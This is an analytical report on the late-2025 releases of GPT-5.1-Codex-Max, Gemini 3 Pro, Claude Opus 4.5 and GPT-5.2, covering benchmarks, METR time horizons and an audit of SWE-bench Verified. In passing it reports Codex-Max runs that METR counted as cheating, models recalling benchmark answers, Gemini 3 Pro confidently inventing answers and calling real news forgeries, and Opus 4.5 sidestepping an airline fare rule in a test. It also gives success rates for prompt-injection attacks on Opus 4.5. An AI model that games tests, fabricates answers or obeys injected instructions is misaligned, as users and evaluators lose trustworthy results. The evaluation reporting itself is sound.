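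OpenAI reported 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Codex-Max, against 73.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex, the model it replaced. The comparison slightly favors the new model, because OpenAI ran Codex-Max at a new "extra high" reasoning effort and the older model at "high". Willison gives Codex-Max's score at "high" as 76.5%, so about 2.8 of the 4.2 points came from the model and 1.4 from longer reasoning. The general-purpose GPT-5.1 had already scored 76.3% at high effort, so the special training can have added very little on this benchmark.

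Codex-Max improved more on the other two tests. On SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI built from paid freelance programming jobs, the score rose from 66.3% to 79.9%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the model operates a computer by typing commands, the score rose from 52.8% to 58.1%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's 54.2%. OpenAI also said that at medium effort the model scored higher on SWE-bench than its predecessor while using 30% fewer reasoning tokens. The Decoder reports that it ran 27% to 42% faster on real tasks.

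OpenAI's 77.9% was the highest SWE-bench score of the day, 0.7 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, or three or four tasks out of 500. If the 500 tasks are treated as a sample of all such tasks, the sampling error on a score near 77% is almost two points, so the lead alone does not show that OpenAI's model was better.

OpenAI also said that 95% of its engineers used Codex every week, and that these engineers had submitted about 70% more code changes since adopting it. Newport and Marcus had said that this kind of evidence, a gain in somebody's actual work, was missing. But the figure comes from the company selling the tool, and the number of code changes doesn't measure their value.

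Codex-Max came out the day after Gemini 3, which made it easier to overlook. In *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews every major model at length, suggested that it was the "real" GPT-5.1. However, OpenAI recommended it only for coding agents.

### Gemini 3 Pro's scores

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in its search engine, chatbot app and developer tools, all on 18 November. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) called the model a big step towards AGI. Google compared it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Willison's *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription* reproduces the comparison as text, which he had Gemini 3 transcribe from a screenshot.

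| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (no tools) | 37.5% | 21.6% | 13.7% | 26.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 4.9% | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| MathArena Apex | 23.4% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 72.1% | 54.5% | 29.3% | 34.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.2% | 59.6% | 77.2% | 76.3% |

Humanity's Last Exam consists of specialist questions from many academic subjects, chosen because earlier models got them wrong. MathArena Apex does something similar with competition mathematics. SimpleQA Verified consists of short factual questions, each with one right answer.

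The table shows both how much Google's own model improved, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, and how much the frontier moved that day, from the best rival to Gemini 3 Pro. These are different evidence about whether progress had stalled. On SWE-bench Verified, Google cut its failure rate from 40.4% to 23.8%, a big gain for its customers, but it only caught up with models that Anthropic and OpenAI were already selling. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.5 points higher than GPT-5.1 and more than three times as high as GPT-5 had in August. Memory is little help on these puzzles, so that gain is hard to explain as better preparation for familiar questions.

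According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever*, Gemini 3 Pro came first on all of the 20 tests that Google chose except SWE-bench Verified. Its author normally regards benchmark scores as mostly noise but was surprised by one of these. Google's comparison left out GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's slower and much more expensive model. The mathematician Daniel Litt tried Gemini 3 on problems that interested him and thought it not quite as good as GPT-5 Pro, despite Gemini 3's MathArena score.

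Google also advertised a score of 1501 on LMArena, a site where users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two ratings has meaning. A model rated 50 points above another should beat it about 57% of the time. The 1500 mark was therefore notable only because no model had passed it before. The votes measure which answer people prefer, which is not always the correct one. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, titled its report *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*.

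Outside testers mostly confirmed the improvement. Artificial Analysis, which had early access, ranked Gemini 3 Pro three points ahead of GPT-5.1 on its index and first on five of the index's ten tests. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called the model the largest leap in a long time. Gemini 3 Pro also took a clear lead, with 69.9%, on WeirdML, in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems and can revise them. WeirdML's designer, Håvard Ihle, noticed that the model barely beat GPT-5.1 on the first attempt but was almost ten points ahead after five. It made better use of the results of its earlier attempts, which weakens Marcus's argument that errors compound over many steps.

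Andrej Karpathy, who also had early access and liked the model, warned people not to trust public benchmarks too much. A company can train on material that closely resembles the test questions without using the questions themselves, and it has strong reasons to do so. Some test designers put a marker string in documents that contain their questions so that companies can filter those documents out. Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company searches for the test text instead of the marker. That would probably catch exact copies but could miss documents that discuss or paraphrase the questions.

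Programmers' opinions varied widely. One thought Gemini 3 Pro worked well for building something from scratch but struggled with big existing codebases, and decided to stick with GPT-5. Another said it was no good for serious coding work and went back to Claude Sonnet 4.5. One user called the model an incremental improvement and said nobody should be disappointed by that any more. These accounts are anecdotal, but they agree with the SWE-bench row, the only one in which Gemini 3 did not lead.

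The gains were large enough to make the unqualified version of the first stall claim, that the best models had nearly stopped improving, hard to defend. But they were uneven, and a user who mainly wanted a coding agent might have noticed little change in the week Gemini 3 launched.

### Deep Think and its cost

Google announced a second set of scores for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons for much longer. People often quoted these as the scores of Gemini 3 itself. The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race* reports that Deep Think scored 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-2, verified the ARC-AGI-2 score.

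Deep Think scored 45.1% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, 14 points more than Gemini 3 Pro, but it cost about 100 times as much to run and was also allowed to write and run code. VentureBeat called the score astonishing and compared it with earlier frontier models' scores in the mid-teens to low twenties. That comparison fairly shows what Google could do regardless of cost. Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1% against GPT-5.1's 17.6% is a better comparison of what customers got from different companies.

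The extra reasoning added only 3.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam. That is about what one would expect if many of the questions require specialist knowledge, because longer reasoning doesn't help a model that never learned the relevant fact.

Customers could not use Deep Think at launch. Google gave it to safety testers first and said Ultra subscribers would get it in the following weeks.

### Did Gemini 3 refute the pretraining stall?

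The argument that Gemini 3 showed scaling still worked rests largely on one post. On launch day Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that the secret of Gemini 3 was better pretraining and better post-training (reproduced in Kellogg 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). He disputed what he called the popular belief that scaling was over, saying that the jump from 2.5 to 3.0 was as big as Google had ever seen, with "no walls in sight". He described post-training as still a "total greenfield".

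Vinyals was in a position to know, but he was also speaking for a company that had just launched a product. Even if he was right, his statement would not by itself refute the stall claim that Newport defended, which was that making models bigger and training them for longer no longer brought worthwhile gains. A company can improve pretraining in other ways, such as choosing better data or changing the model's design so that it learns more from the same computing, and his phrase "improving pre-training" covers these too.

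The few details Google published suggest that the gains did not come from size alone. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) attributes them partly to changes in the architecture. According to gdymind's unofficial notes on a talk by the Gemini team, its members doubted they were running out of pretraining data, had used only part of their video, and had spent plenty of time filtering out poor material, such as text written by weaker models.

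The model card discloses a fair amount about what kind of model Gemini 3 Pro is:

- It is not a modified version of an earlier model.
- Google trained it on its own chips, called TPUs, with text, code, images, audio and video.
- Its training data ends in January 2025.
- It is a "sparse mixture-of-experts" model.

The last item affects estimates of the model's size. An ordinary model uses all of its parameters, the numbers set during training, for every token it processes. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups called experts, and a small built-in selector activates only a few experts for each token. The total number of parameters can therefore grow a lot while the computation needed for each answer hardly changes.

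Google did not publish the parameter count, the training compute, or how much of the improvement came from pretraining and how much from post-training. Anyone testing Vinyals's statement would need all three figures.

Outsiders tried to estimate the size anyway and got contradictory results. Kellogg passed on an estimate of 7.5 trillion parameters, which assumed that Google stores each parameter in a compact four-bit format. A day later he cut it to about 5 trillion because he found no evidence that Google's latest chip supports the format. Other people on the same network were convinced that the model was small because it answered quickly. Kellogg replied, correctly, that speed shows only that the model is a sparse mixture of experts, so speed doesn't show that the model is large either.

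Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, wrote that Gemini 3 had one trillion parameters, the same number as Gemini 2.5, but gave no source. Google has confirmed none of these figures. Kellogg and Tunguz both used their numbers to argue that pretraining still scaled, Kellogg because the model was much larger than its predecessor and Tunguz even though it was the same size. Tunguz made the strongest claim, writing that Gemini 3 proved the scaling laws intact and, together with Nvidia's sales figures, refuted the idea that progress had hit a wall.

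Tunguz's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. A scaling law relates prediction error to model size and amount of training for a fixed method. If Google got a much better model out of the same number of parameters, it either trained the model on far more data or improved the method. A better method lowers the error at every scale, but it doesn't show whether further scaling still reduces error. Only training on far more data would support Tunguz, and he offered no evidence that Google did so.

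The factual tests provide better evidence. A model learns most of the obscure facts it knows during pretraining, from the text it is trained on. Reinforcement learning teaches them poorly because it mostly strengthens what a model can already sometimes do. Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 54.5% to 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified therefore suggests that its pretraining was better in some way. Artificial Analysis added that among open models, whose sizes are public, the larger ones tend to answer more factual questions correctly, and inferred that Gemini 3 Pro was very large, perhaps comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. This inference is reasonable, but Anthropic has not published the size of Opus 4.1 either, and cleaner data could raise factual accuracy without a larger model.

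Google could have settled the matter by publishing the prediction errors of the two pretrained models and the computing each one used, or by giving both models identical post-training and comparing the results. Outsiders could do neither, because Google sold access only to the finished model.

Gemini 3 weakened the case for a pretraining stall, which had rested on disappointing models from OpenAI, xAI and Meta. Kellogg quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, on "recurring frontier lab gossip" that OpenAI had pushed post-training very hard on top of weaker pretraining, while Google's pretraining was spectacular. If the gossip is even partly true, some of what Newport took for a general limit was one company's trouble with one large model. Newport's statement that the approach had "stopped working across the board" now looked too strong. It was still as unclear as it had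 been in August whether a run ten times larger would have been worth its cost.

### More right answers, and more confident wrong ones

Gemini 3 Pro was accurate on factual questions, but testers found an accompanying fault within days. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining does not affect it. Gemini 3 Pro got 53% right, against a previous best of 39%, and scored +13, against an earlier record of +2.

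The same test also yields a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis takes all the questions that a model did not answer correctly and works out how often it gave a false answer instead of declining. For Gemini 3 Pro the rate was 88%. For GPT-5.1 it was 51%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 48%, and for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, 26%. (The Decoder gave 88% as the model's accuracy in knowledge tests, which looks like a misreading of this figure.)

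Out of 100 such questions, Gemini 3 Pro would answer about 53 correctly and 41 incorrectly, and decline to answer the other 6. A model that also got 53 right, but declined the rest as often as GPT-5.1 does, would give only 24 wrong answers. The comparison isn't quite even, because a model that gets more questions right is left with harder ones, which it may be more likely to answer wrongly. That is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 88% to 51%.

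This complicates the fifth stall claim, that nobody was fixing hallucination. With GPT-5, OpenAI had emphasized fewer falsehoods, whereas Google aimed mainly for more correct answers. Hassabis and colleagues cited the SimpleQA score as a sign of great progress on factual accuracy and said Google's model was highly reliable. Its model card gives no hallucination figure and lists hallucinations only as a general limitation of such models. Both companies could claim progress on factual accuracy, but Google's kind is less useful to someone who can't check the answers.

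Users reported many examples. One asked for the transcript of a recording and got an invented conversation, followed by a reply that the model could not read audio files. In the best-known case, Karpathy had forgotten to turn on the search tool, and the model's replies denied that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles and pictures, it produced detailed arguments that they were forgeries. Once he turned search on, it looked up the date and corrected its answer.

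Elicit, a company that makes software for searching scientific papers, ran a more careful comparison. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 95% of Elicit's test questions about papers, compared with about 90% for the company's existing system. But in 6% of cases Gemini wrongly reported that a paper did not contain the answer, which the existing system never did. Gemini also tended to play down disagreements. When asked about hydrocortisone for septic shock, it mentioned two major trials that contradict each other without explaining why they differed. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Elicit's co-founder, concluded that the model traded carefulness for higher average accuracy.

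Mowshowitz reached much the same view in his review. He thought Gemini 3 Pro was the model most likely to give the right answer, and he made it his default for most things outside programming. He also called hallucination its central problem, and said he had not seen people complain about it as much with GPT-5 or the recent Claude models. He thought Google had trained the model so hard to hit targets that it would produce whatever looked like the expected answer, even when it had none. This is a guess, since he had no access to Google's training methods, but it is consistent with the model almost never declining to answer on AA-Omniscience.

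## Claude Opus 4.5 and the coding agents, 24 November 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, six days after Gemini 3 Pro and five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It narrowly beat them on some benchmarks and lost to them on others, but many programmers came to see it as the turning point for coding agents. Part of the reason is its lower price, which meant many more people could afford to use Anthropic's best model all day. The rest is probably its performance on long jobs, which most benchmarks measure badly.

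### Scores and price

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents the model as the best in the world for coding, agents and computer use. The main evidence was a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software faults. According to Anthropic's figures, listed by VentureBeat, that was 3 points ahead of Codex-Max, 3.7 ahead of Anthropic's cheaper September model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 4.7 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

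Opus 4.5's lead over Codex-Max on SWE-bench is 15 tasks out of 500, or 3 points. Anthropic averaged five runs, which reduces the effect of chance, but the companies also use different software to run the test. According to Anthropic's footnotes, Gemini 3 Pro's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose to 56.7%, from the 54.2% Google had reported, after Anthropic reduced crashes in the system that hosted the test. That 2.5-point gain had nothing to do with the model, and it is nearly as large as Opus 4.5's lead on SWE-bench.

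Results elsewhere were mixed. Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.5 Benchmarks* gives 37.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, about six points more than Gemini 3 Pro, a large gain for one week, and more than twice GPT-5.1's score. On the specialist questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4.5 was about seven points behind Gemini 3 Pro without web search and about two points behind with it. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Artificial Analysis's independent index put Opus 4.5 at 70, level with GPT-5.1 and behind Gemini 3 Pro's 73. However, Opus 4.5 came first on the firm's hardest command-line test, with 44%.

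The price changed much more than the scores. The previous Opus cost $15 per million tokens sent to the model and $75 per million tokens it wrote, and Opus 4.5 cost $5 and $25. Willison (2025) called the cut a big relief in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 and $15, a fifth of the old Opus price, and scored higher than the old Opus on Artificial Analysis's index, 63 against 59. Few customers therefore had good reason to pay for Opus before November, and for many of them Opus 4.5 was the first Opus they used regularly. Anthropic also raised the limits on its more expensive subscriptions, so those subscribers could use about as much Opus as they had previously used Sonnet.

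Anthropic said the new model also needed far fewer tokens. At medium effort it matched Sonnet 4.5's best SWE-bench score with 76% fewer output tokens, so at list prices, output that cost $15 with Sonnet would cost about $6 with Opus. At the highest effort, Opus 4.5 scored 4.3 points higher than Sonnet with 48% fewer output tokens, which would cost $13. (The published scores, 80.9% and 77.2%, differ by only 3.7 points, so the efficiency comparison probably used other runs.) These figures exclude input tokens, which cost more with Opus than with Sonnet and can be a large part of an agent's bill because agents read so many files.

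Opus 4.5 made Anthropic's best model affordable for people who already used Claude, but it still cost more to run than Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1. Running the full Artificial Analysis index cost $1,498 on Opus 4.5, $1,201 on Gemini 3 Pro and $859 on GPT-5.1, even though Opus used only 48 million tokens, compared with 92 million for Gemini and 81 million for GPT-5.1.

### The hiring test

Anthropic gives applicants for performance engineering, the work of making software run faster, a difficult two-hour take-home exam. It reported that Opus 4.5 had scored higher within the time limit than any human candidate ever had. This claim, which Anthropic published with a footnote, spread the furthest outside the profession.

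According to the footnote, the model made several attempts in parallel and the system selected from them. Anthropic does not give the number of attempts or explain how the system chose. If a judge without access to the exam's marking picked the answer, the procedure is a fair, though expensive, way of using the model. If the system chose using the exam scores, the result is closer to letting one applicant sit the exam many times and recording the best mark, whereas human candidates had one attempt.

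Anthropic also ran the model without a time limit inside Claude Code, its coding agent, where it matched the best human candidate's score. That result is easier to interpret because anyone could buy the product tested. Both results come from a private exam that outsiders cannot repeat. Anthropic acknowledged that the exam does not test collaboration, communication or the instincts that people develop over years.

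### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Anthropic's headline score came from SWE-bench Verified. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI had reviewed the 138 of the 500 tasks that its older model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests rejected correct repairs because they required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the problem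 description did not ask for. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that repaired three faults. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no honest repair could pass any of them, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above Opus 4.5's. That would explain why scores had bunched together, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, as OpenAI noted. Someone who used this benchmark to judge whether progress had stalled would have seen scores flatten at least partly because of the test itself.

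The audit also found that models remembered some tasks from training, which pushes their scores up. SWE-bench tasks come from public software projects, whose code many companies use for training. To find out what models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question Opus 4.5, a version of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. For one task, Opus 4.5 named the file and method that the human fix had changed and quoted a comment from the old code word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning drew on the release notes of a later version of the software, which it could only have known about from training.

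The 80.9% score understates Opus 4.5's skill if the tests rejected good repairs, and overstates it if the model remembered some of the answers. The audit does not show which effect was larger. OpenAI had a commercial reason to discredit a test on which a competitor had taken the lead, but some of the most damaging examples in the audit concern OpenAI's own model.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited the benchmark for similar faults.

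At the launch, Anthropic described a related problem with a customer service test called τ2-bench. In one task, a distressed airline passenger wants to change the flight on a basic economy booking. The airline's rules forbid this, so the model is supposed to refuse. Opus 4.5 noticed that the rules let any passenger upgrade their cabin, and let passengers in a higher cabin change their flights, so it suggested upgrading first and then changing the flight. The test counted this as a failure. As models improve, they are more likely to find correct answers that a test's designers did not think of.

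### METR's time horizons

METR published its measurement of Opus 4.5 on 19 December. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, the longest METR had published. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only 27 minutes.

A month earlier, METR had estimated Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes for 50% success and about 30 minutes for 80%, and called this an on-trend improvement on GPT-5. Opus 4.5's horizon was much longer than Codex-Max's at 50% and slightly shorter at 80%.

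The shape of the fitted curve explains how this can happen. METR models the chance of success on a task as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The two published horizons for each model are enough to work out β, which is about 0.58 for Opus 4.5 and 0.82 for Codex-Max. Opus 4.5 has the flatter curve. The curves give these chances of success:

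| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 92% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 69% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 42% | 53% |

METR's estimates give Opus 4.5 no advantage over a model released five days earlier on tasks shorter than about 40 minutes. Opus 4.5 leads on longer tasks, by 11 points at four hours, but the four-hour estimate depends on few tasks.

METR's old suite had 170 tasks, and only 14 of them took a person eight hours or more. (The Decoder reported that the test covers only 14 samples, which is wrong for the suite as a whole.) The estimate for Opus 4.5 was therefore very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes (under two hours to more than 21). METR considered the upper end implausible.

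In January METR (2026) released a new suite with 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes, and the interval narrowed to between 170 and 729 minutes. The long tasks were still a weak point, because people had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions and METR had estimated the length of the others. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed.

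METR measured the other late-2025 models on the new suite at the start of February. Wikiwand, which republishes Wikipedia's article on METR, gives these figures:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 3 h 57 min | 43 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | 3 h 57 min | 41 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 5 h 20 min | 42 min |
| GPT-5.2 (high effort) | 11 December | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |

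The order of publication made Opus 4.5 look more exceptional than it was. People who followed METR in December saw the longest time horizon jump from less than three hours to almost five, with no figure for Gemini 3 Pro. In METR's January list of results from the old suite, Opus 4.5's horizon is 67% longer than Codex-Max's. On the new suite, it is 35% longer, Gemini 3 Pro is level with Codex-Max, and GPT-5.2, released less than three weeks after Opus 4.5, has a longer horizon than Opus 4.5. At 80% success, the horizons of the three November models are within two minutes of each other.

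METR then found a mistake in its calculation and corrected it on 3 March. METR (2026) explained later that month that the fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat. This lengthened the 50% horizon for the strongest models and generally shortened the 80% horizon for all models. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would reduce Opus 4.5's 50% horizon from 320 minutes to 256. The February figures in the table appear to predate the correction.

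Other choices in the method affect the gap between the two horizons. A model sometimes fails a task that should be trivial, and the fitted curve flattens to allow for this, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. METR tested this effect on Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5. When it counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, despite the better results, and the 80% horizon almost doubled. Task lengths are also uncertain, and METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Some of the gap between Opus 4.5's horizons may therefore come from the method. METR still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction.

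METR's report on Codex-Max shows how much the set-up matters. Leaving out seven faulty tasks would have raised the model's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting the runs in which the model cheated as successes would have given 3 hours 50 minutes. When METR ran the model inside OpenAI's own Codex software, the horizon seemed to drop below an hour, probably because OpenAI designed Codex for a different way of working.

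METR also found that agents generally did better on such tests than in messier settings. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In a January article for METR (2026), a researcher who helped create the time-horizon method complained that many readers overstated the precision of the figures and drew conclusions that the evidence did not fully support.

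Opus 4.5 was probably better than its November rivals on tasks that take a person several hours, though nobody could measure the difference well. METR found no sign that it was better on short tasks.

### Two programmers' experience

Willison's launch-day article says that he used a preview of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code over the weekend before the release to work on sqlite-utils, a database tool he maintains. The model did most of the work on a new test version, including several large reorganisations of the code. In two days it produced 20 sets of changes that touched 39 files, added 2,022 lines and deleted 1,173.

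His preview expired at 8 p.m. on Sunday with a few problems left to fix. He switched back to Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He concluded that production coding was a less effective way to judge a new model than he had expected. He did not rule out that Opus 4.5 was better, but he could not say with confidence that his work had shown a meaningful difference.

He blamed himself for part of this. He used to keep a collection of tasks that the best models couldn't quite do, but models had solved them one by one and he had not found replacements. He wanted companies to publish examples of prompts on which the previous model failed and the new one succeeded, and said such an example would excite him more than a gain of a few points on a benchmark.

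Willison used Opus 4.5 for the large reorganisations, then Sonnet 4.5 for the remaining work, which may have been easier and was in code that Opus had just tidied. He judged the pace by feel. An experienced programmer who reviews everything an agent writes may also be the slowest part of the process, in which case a better agent would not speed him up much. Even so, his account is strong evidence that users would not have noticed, in two days of ordinary work, the overwhelming improvement that headlines about the hiring test would have led readers to expect.

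In *Are we in a GPT-4-style leap that evals can't see?*, Alderson also says he noticed "absolutely no difference" between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 at first. After longer use, he realised he was interrupting Opus much less often. He could work for an hour or more without having to stop it from going badly wrong, and his corrections had become minor. With Sonnet, he had sometimes had to ask why it had installed a new web framework. He gave Opus complex jobs that he would have had to supervise closely with Sonnet, such as analysing a huge dataset and building dashboards from it, and found far fewer mistakes in the results than he expected.

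Alderson thinks standard tests miss this because they run a model in isolation and mark the result pass or fail. He agrees a plan with an agent, watches its output and steps in when something looks wrong. How often he has to step in matters a great deal to him but doesn't affect any benchmark score. He did not count his interruptions, and he estimated his improvements by feel, as Willison did. But his account would explain why opinion took weeks to change. Someone who tries a new model with a few questions, or for one weekend, will mostly see whether it can do a task at all, and it takes many long jobs to see whether it can be left alone.

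### Fifty steps

In 2025 Marcus used a compounding argument to predict that agents would stay unreliable. The same argument shows how a small gain in reliability could matter this much. The table applies it to a 50-step job, again assuming that one mistake ruins the job and that the steps are equally reliable and independent.

| Chance that one step goes right | Chance that all 50 go right | Average number of steps per mistake |
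|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 50 |
| 99% | 61% | 100 |
| 99.5% | 78% | 200 |

A benchmark that tested single steps would show a gain of 1.5 points, from 98% to 99.5%, which would look like a minor update, but the user's experience changes far more. At 98%, an agent fails at most of its jobs, and somebody has to watch it. At 99.5%, it finishes nearly four out of five and can run four times as long, on average, before it needs a correction. Marcus's argument applies equally to improvements, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job that an agent can manage.

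These figures are illustrative, not measurements of Opus 4.5. The closest evidence is a testimonial in Anthropic's announcement, in which an early customer reported that errors in using tools and in building the code had both fallen by 50% to 75%. If that held generally, it would correspond to moving down one or two rows of the table. But Anthropic chose the testimonials, and this one gives neither the starting error rate nor the number of jobs.

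The assumption that steps are equally hard and independent is also unrealistic. An agent that catches half of its mistakes before they do harm gains as much as one that makes half as many. Some steps are much harder than others, and failures cluster in particular jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks taking a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. If mistakes were independent and equally likely everywhere, most tasks would show mixed results.

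METR's figures for Opus 4.5 fit the illustration badly for the same reason. If mistakes came at a constant rate and longer tasks simply had more steps, the 80% horizon would always be about 32% of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes on the old suite and 103 on the new one, but METR measured 27 and 42. The model failed short tasks far more often than its success on long ones would suggest, even allowing for METR's warning that its method understates 80% horizons. The improvement was mainly in its ability to complete long tasks. That is consistent with both programmers' reports, since someone who hands over a whole afternoon's work would notice the difference sooner than someone fixing one small problem after another.

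Repetition also helps attackers who use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document in the hope that an agent will read and obey them. Anthropic said Opus 4.5 was harder to trick in this way than any other frontier model. In the chart that Willison describes, a single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, 12.5% against Gemini 3 Pro and 12.6% against GPT-5.1. The success rate against Opus 4.5 rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, those rates would have been 38% and 99%, so some of the defences held through all hundred attempts, but most did not. Willison advised developers to keep designing their software on the assumption that a determined attacker will find a way to trick the model.

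## GPT-5.2 and the other December releases

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff and told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. It set records on several benchmarks, but the public response was subdued. DeepSeek and Google also released much cheaper models that month.

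### The code red

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) summarises reports on the memo from *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Information*. Altman wanted ChatGPT to respond faster, fail less often, adapt better to each user and answer a wider range of questions. To free up staff, he delayed work on advertising, on agents for shopping and health, and on a personal assistant called Pulse.

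According to Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, he was worried because Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, and visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen in November. ChatGPT was still well ahead, with more than 800 million users a week. Kahn et al. also report rumours that many of OpenAI's large pretraining runs in 2025 had failed to produce better models, which matches gossip Lambert had passed on in November.

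OpenAI planned to end the code red after eight weeks, with a second product update in late January. The company had declared code reds before. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, says in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that OpenAI does so when it wants everyone to focus on one topic. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt the company less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

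OpenAI was already developing GPT-5.2 before the code red. Fidji Simo, who runs the company's applications business, said the model had been in the works for months, though the extra resources from the code red helped with the launch. Matt Shumer, an outside tester, had access from 25 November, six days before the memo. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some employees had wanted more time to improve the model and that executives overruled them.

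Because a competitor had a better model, OpenAI postponed projects it expected to bring in revenue. Its leaders evidently did not think all the good models had become interchangeable. But Altman also gave high priority to speed and personalisation, product features that are weak evidence of how capable the models were.

### The ARC-AGI-2 record

GPT-5.2 came in three versions: Instant for quick answers, Thinking for harder problems, and the slower and much more expensive Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports scores of 52.9% for Thinking and 54.2% for Pro on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. GPT-5.1 had scored 17.6% a month earlier, and ARC Prize had listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model at 37.6%.

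The test set has only 120 puzzles, so Pro's lead over Thinking is just one or two puzzles. Pro cost $15.72 per puzzle and Thinking $1.90, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, an article by DeepLearning.AI.

A score of 54% was not new either. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a system by the start-up Poetiq that reached it with Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq wrote a refinement harness, software that repeatedly has a model propose a solution, gathers feedback on it and asks for a better one. The harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. GPT-5.2 Thinking got almost the same score for about a sixteenth of that cost, without special software. The drop in cost was arguably a bigger advance than the record score.

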